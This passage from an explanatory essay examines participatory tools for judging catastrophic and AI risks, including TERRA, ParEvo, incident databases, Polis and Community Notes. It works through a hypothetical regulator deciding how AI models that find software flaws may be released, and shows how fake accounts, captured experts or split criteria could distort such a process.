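Another danger is that most of the forecasters could be AI systems with similar training. Suppose 1,000 AI agents have errors with a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for correlated judges, they are equivalent to about 1.25 independent forecasters. If 50 people also take part and every forecast counts equally, the agents will still have 95% of the weight. Zhang and his colleagues want to reward forecasters whose errors differ from everyone else's and to run competing simulations. The reward would have to depend on accuracy too, because someone who guesses at random also makes errors unlike everyone else's.

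Rich traders could distort prices, and the platform's operators could claim to speak for humanity. The proposed defences include audits, appeals to human reviewers, shared control and a "right to fork", which would let dissatisfied participants take the data and rules and start a rival platform. Forking would limit the operators' power over participants, but a government could still consult whichever platform produced the most convenient answer.

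Zhang and his colleagues increase this danger by describing the platform as an organ of "collective consciousness", which they think should have the final say over the future's direction. People may expect something without wanting it, so a million participants who put the chance of worldwide surveillance at 60% haven't voted for it. The platform could inform a decision about which risks to accept, but it would need a separate procedure for asking people what they value.

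The timetable is also worrying because Zhang and his colleagues would offer users searches of the future after five to 15 years, before finishing the rules for handling the forecasts' influence.

### Tools that people already use

Existing tools are much more modest, and their records show how many people keep contributing. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) describes The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a database of research on global catastrophes. Anyone could join and judge from abstracts whether papers were relevant.

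TERRA was open to anyone, but it depended heavily on a group about the size of an expert committee. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts. Only 19 of them assessed 500 or more, and eight of those 19 worked at the Cambridge centre that ran the project. The organisers had offered co-authorship of the resulting paper to everyone who reached 500, which probably encouraged people to do so.

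The participants often disagreed about which papers were relevant. Among papers that at least two people had assessed and at least one had called relevant, average agreement was only 56%. The organisers also trained software to predict relevance. At its most cautious setting, it cut the unread abstracts that people needed to check from 2,758 to 1,258, while missing an estimated 4% of the relevant papers. A stricter setting left only 243 to check but missed about half of the relevant papers. That might be acceptable for a quick overview, but a risk assessor could miss the only paper describing an overlooked danger.

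Unlike TERRA, which helps people find evidence, ParEvo helps them imagine events for which there is none. *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A facilitator writes the opening paragraph of a story about the future, and each participant anonymously adds what happens next. Everyone then reads the additions and chooses one to continue. After several rounds, the surviving stories form a branching tree, and participants say which futures they find most and least likely or desirable.

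Organisers had completed 19 exercises by mid-2022. The Cambridge centre ran two of these, in which participants made 93% of the 88 expected contributions and 96% of the 80 expected. The groups were small and each participant had to write eight paragraphs, whereas TERRA's volunteers faced thousands of abstracts. People may be more likely to finish a short task with a clear end, though two exercises are little evidence for this.

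It is harder to tell whether ParEvo changed any decisions. Davies and colleagues say that some facilitators hoped to influence a strategic plan or a risk procedure, but facilitators don't have to report what happened afterwards. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which researchers explored the future of their own field. They concluded that the field needed ways to resolve conflicts and judge whether it was making progress.

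Public AI incident databases collect reports of past events. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts reports from anyone, and editors review them before publication. Researchers can use these records to estimate risk and to check their estimates against what has happened. But reporting is uneven, and sources differ widely on how much damage an incident caused, warns *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop with 22 experts. Records often don't specify which tools were involved, and it can be hard to tell whether an AI system or a person was responsible.

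A rising count can therefore be misleading. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and people report 10% of them one year and 30% the next, the database will show an increase from 100 to 300. Incident databases are better for learning what kinds of incidents can happen than for measuring how often they happen.

### Who takes part and how much each person counts

A platform that influences decisions will attract manipulation, so its organisers may want to check participants' identities. Such checks would have stopped one student from filing 7.7 million comments on net neutrality. Zhang and his colleagues want proof that each participant is a real and separate person. However, identity checks can exclude people without official papers and frighten employees who want to report their own company. A separate organisation could confirm each person's identity and issue an anonymous code, so the platform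 never learned the person's name. That organisation would need protection from hackers and governments. Identity checks also don't stop real people from copying a campaign's text.

Organisers also have to decide whether everyone's answers should count equally. Giving more weight to people with good records usually improves the accuracy of forecasts that can soon be checked. It also makes fake accounts less useful, because a new account has no record. But it favours people who have time to make many forecasts, and a good record on everyday questions is weak evidence of skill at judging extreme risks. Equal weights make more sense for value judgments, where a forecasting record is irrelevant.

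### Ranking by agreement across groups

Some platforms reward contributions that appeal to people who usually disagree. On Polis, an online discussion tool, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. One of its measures roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 900 participants belong to one group and 100 to another:

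| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted customers should get AI models that find software flaws | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Companies should warn hospitals before releasing such models | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 0.46 |

A simple majority vote would rank vetting first, but Polis's measure favours the warning, because both groups support it.

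Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on the social network X, uses a related method. Its algorithm fits an equation to users' ratings of each note:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If only people with one viewpoint like a note, the equation attributes their ratings to the note's slant, and its helpfulness score stays low. The note appears publicly only if that score is high enough.

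This kind of ranking makes it harder for the largest group to dominate, and a campaign can't win just by bringing in more of its own supporters. But it can still use fake accounts to pose as the opposition. In the Polis example, 100 fake accounts could vote like the smaller group on everything except vetting. Support for vetting in that group would rise from 20% to 60%, which would raise vetting's product to 0.54 and put it first.

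Agreement across groups is also a poor test of truth. Americans with different values disagree sharply about the risk of climate change, so a platform that ranked warnings by agreement might rank an accurate climate warning low. It could also favour vague statements, such as "AI should be safe", because almost everyone agrees with them. Ranking by agreement is more useful for finding conditions that opposing groups would accept than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

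### Reasons, secrets and replies

Publishing participants' reasons lets others find mistakes in them, such as an assumption that all hospitals update their software every month. But later participants may copy a persuasive argument, and some explanations would help attackers. Jackson and her colleagues suggest that the structure of a risk model, meaning which events lead to which, is often more useful to outsiders and less sensitive than the exact figures.

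People with dangerous evidence need a separate channel. Participants in the workshop proposed an independent body to receive reports, similar to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and legal protection for anyone who discloses a risk in good faith before there is a remedy. This would bring in evidence that companies and employees now have good reasons to hide. But outsiders can't check a secret report, and a careless company might disclose a flaw just to escape liability. The law could protect the disclosure and still hold the company liable for any harm the flaw caused.

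A right of appeal can correct mistakes, such as a moderator deleting a genuine warning as spam. It also gives companies with good lawyers a way to delay rules. It would help to set short deadlines and keep safety measures in force during appeals. People shouldn't hear appeals against their own decisions.

Finally, the law could require decision-makers to answer recommendations publicly and give reasons, instead of relying on a politician's promise, as in France. Participants would still have no power over the result, and officials might send everyone the same polite reply.

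Participation can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Bergsma and Maussen, in *Can Public Distrust of Risk Regulators Be Overcome?*, argue that regulators will always need some authority based on expertise. Democracies can compensate for this by opening up the process or holding regulators to account, but there is a trade-off between the two. For example, if 500 people help write a rule that fails, the official who signed it can blame them.

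### An illustration: software that finds flaws

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a regulator must decide how companies may release AI models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. The West German energy study took three years and the New Jersey project about 13 months, far too slow for judging each new model. The regulator therefore asks for a standing rule and offers three options instead of a yes-or-no question: release to everyone, release only to vetted customers, or a six-month wait while defenders repair their systems.

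A hospital technician proves to a separate organisation that she is a real person, then writes on the public platform that many hospital scanners run old software that nobody can update. Attackers could use the list of scanners, so she sends it through the protected channel. Thousands of other people also respond. Staff put similar submissions together and rank them by how much different groups of people agree with them, but engineers check every specific report of serious danger, even if only one person supports it.

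Researchers interview developers, hospitals, patients, security firms and small businesses, and merge their concerns into four criteria. Three teams of specialists then estimate how each option would perform. A few of the specialists have clearance to see the list of scanners, and they publish only their conclusion. Forecasters with good records estimate how many attacks to expect in the next year. The specialists publish their reasons and the range of their estimates, and the organisers convert the central estimates into scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

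Four panels of 25 randomly chosen citizens question the specialists and interest groups. On average, they choose these weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Release to everyone | Vetted customers | Six-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting patients | 40% | 20 | 70 | 85 |
| Limiting financial losses | 20% | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| Helping defenders find flaws | 30% | 90 | 75 | 20 |
| Fair access to the technology | 10% | 100 | 40 | 10 |
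| Weighted total | | 51 | 68.5 | 57 |

Three panels recommend release to vetted customers. The fourth prefers the wait, because hospitals need time to disconnect the old scanners from the internet. The regulator must answer within 60 days. It chooses vetted release but requires companies to warn hospitals a month in advance, and explains why it considers a month long enough. A small security firm appeals because it can't afford the vetting fee, and the appeal body orders a lower fee for small firms.

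A temporary panel can't update its advice, so the rule also requires the regulator to suspend new releases and convene new panels if successful attacks on hospitals exceed the top of the specialists' range.

### Where someone could still distort the result

A captured expert could do the most damage at the estimation stage. If the organisers had relied on one captured team, it could have raised the patient-safety score for general release from 20 to 60 and lowered the vetted option's score for helping defenders from 75 to 65. General release would then have scored 67 overall and vetted release 65.5. If the organisers had averaged the scores of three teams and only one was captured, vetted release would still have scored higher, at about 67.5 to 56.3. The captured team would also have had to defend its unusual scores in front of the others. Three teams with the same funder offer much less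 protection. Jackson and her colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random and not letting the same organisation both advise a developer and audit it.

A coordinated campaign would struggle to influence panels chosen by lottery, so it might try to influence the criteria instead. Suppose groups funded by a developer ask for separate criteria on access for schools, researchers, small firms and hobbyists. If citizens give each of these the 10% weight they had given to access as a whole, the weights add up to 130%. After the organisers scale them back to 100%, general release wins by 62.3 to 61.9, even though nobody has lied or changed an estimate. The organisers can prevent this by having citizens weight access as a whole first and then divide that weight among the narrower criteria.

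A hostile foreign government could issue genuine identity papers to invented people and use them to flood the public platform. It could also recruit a specialist with clearance and obtain the list of scanners, which would do harm even if the regulator made the right decision. If that government allowed companies on its territory to release similar models publicly, criminals could use those models against hospitals anywhere. No national procedure can prevent that without an agreement between governments.

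If the hostile government runs the process, it can appoint the regulator, choose the organisers or reject the recommendation with an empty explanation. The organisers are also an attractive target, as with the European code of practice. In Renn's procedure, the research team drafts the value tree, the summary of expert estimates and the citizens' report. The interest groups, experts and citizens each approve their own part, so they can catch a false summary.

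Participants are less likely to notice a missing option. If the regulator never offers a ban, for example, the specialists won't estimate its effects and citizens may assume it is impossible. Renn lets panels add their own options, but this helps little unless the organisers also set aside time and money for the experts to assess them.
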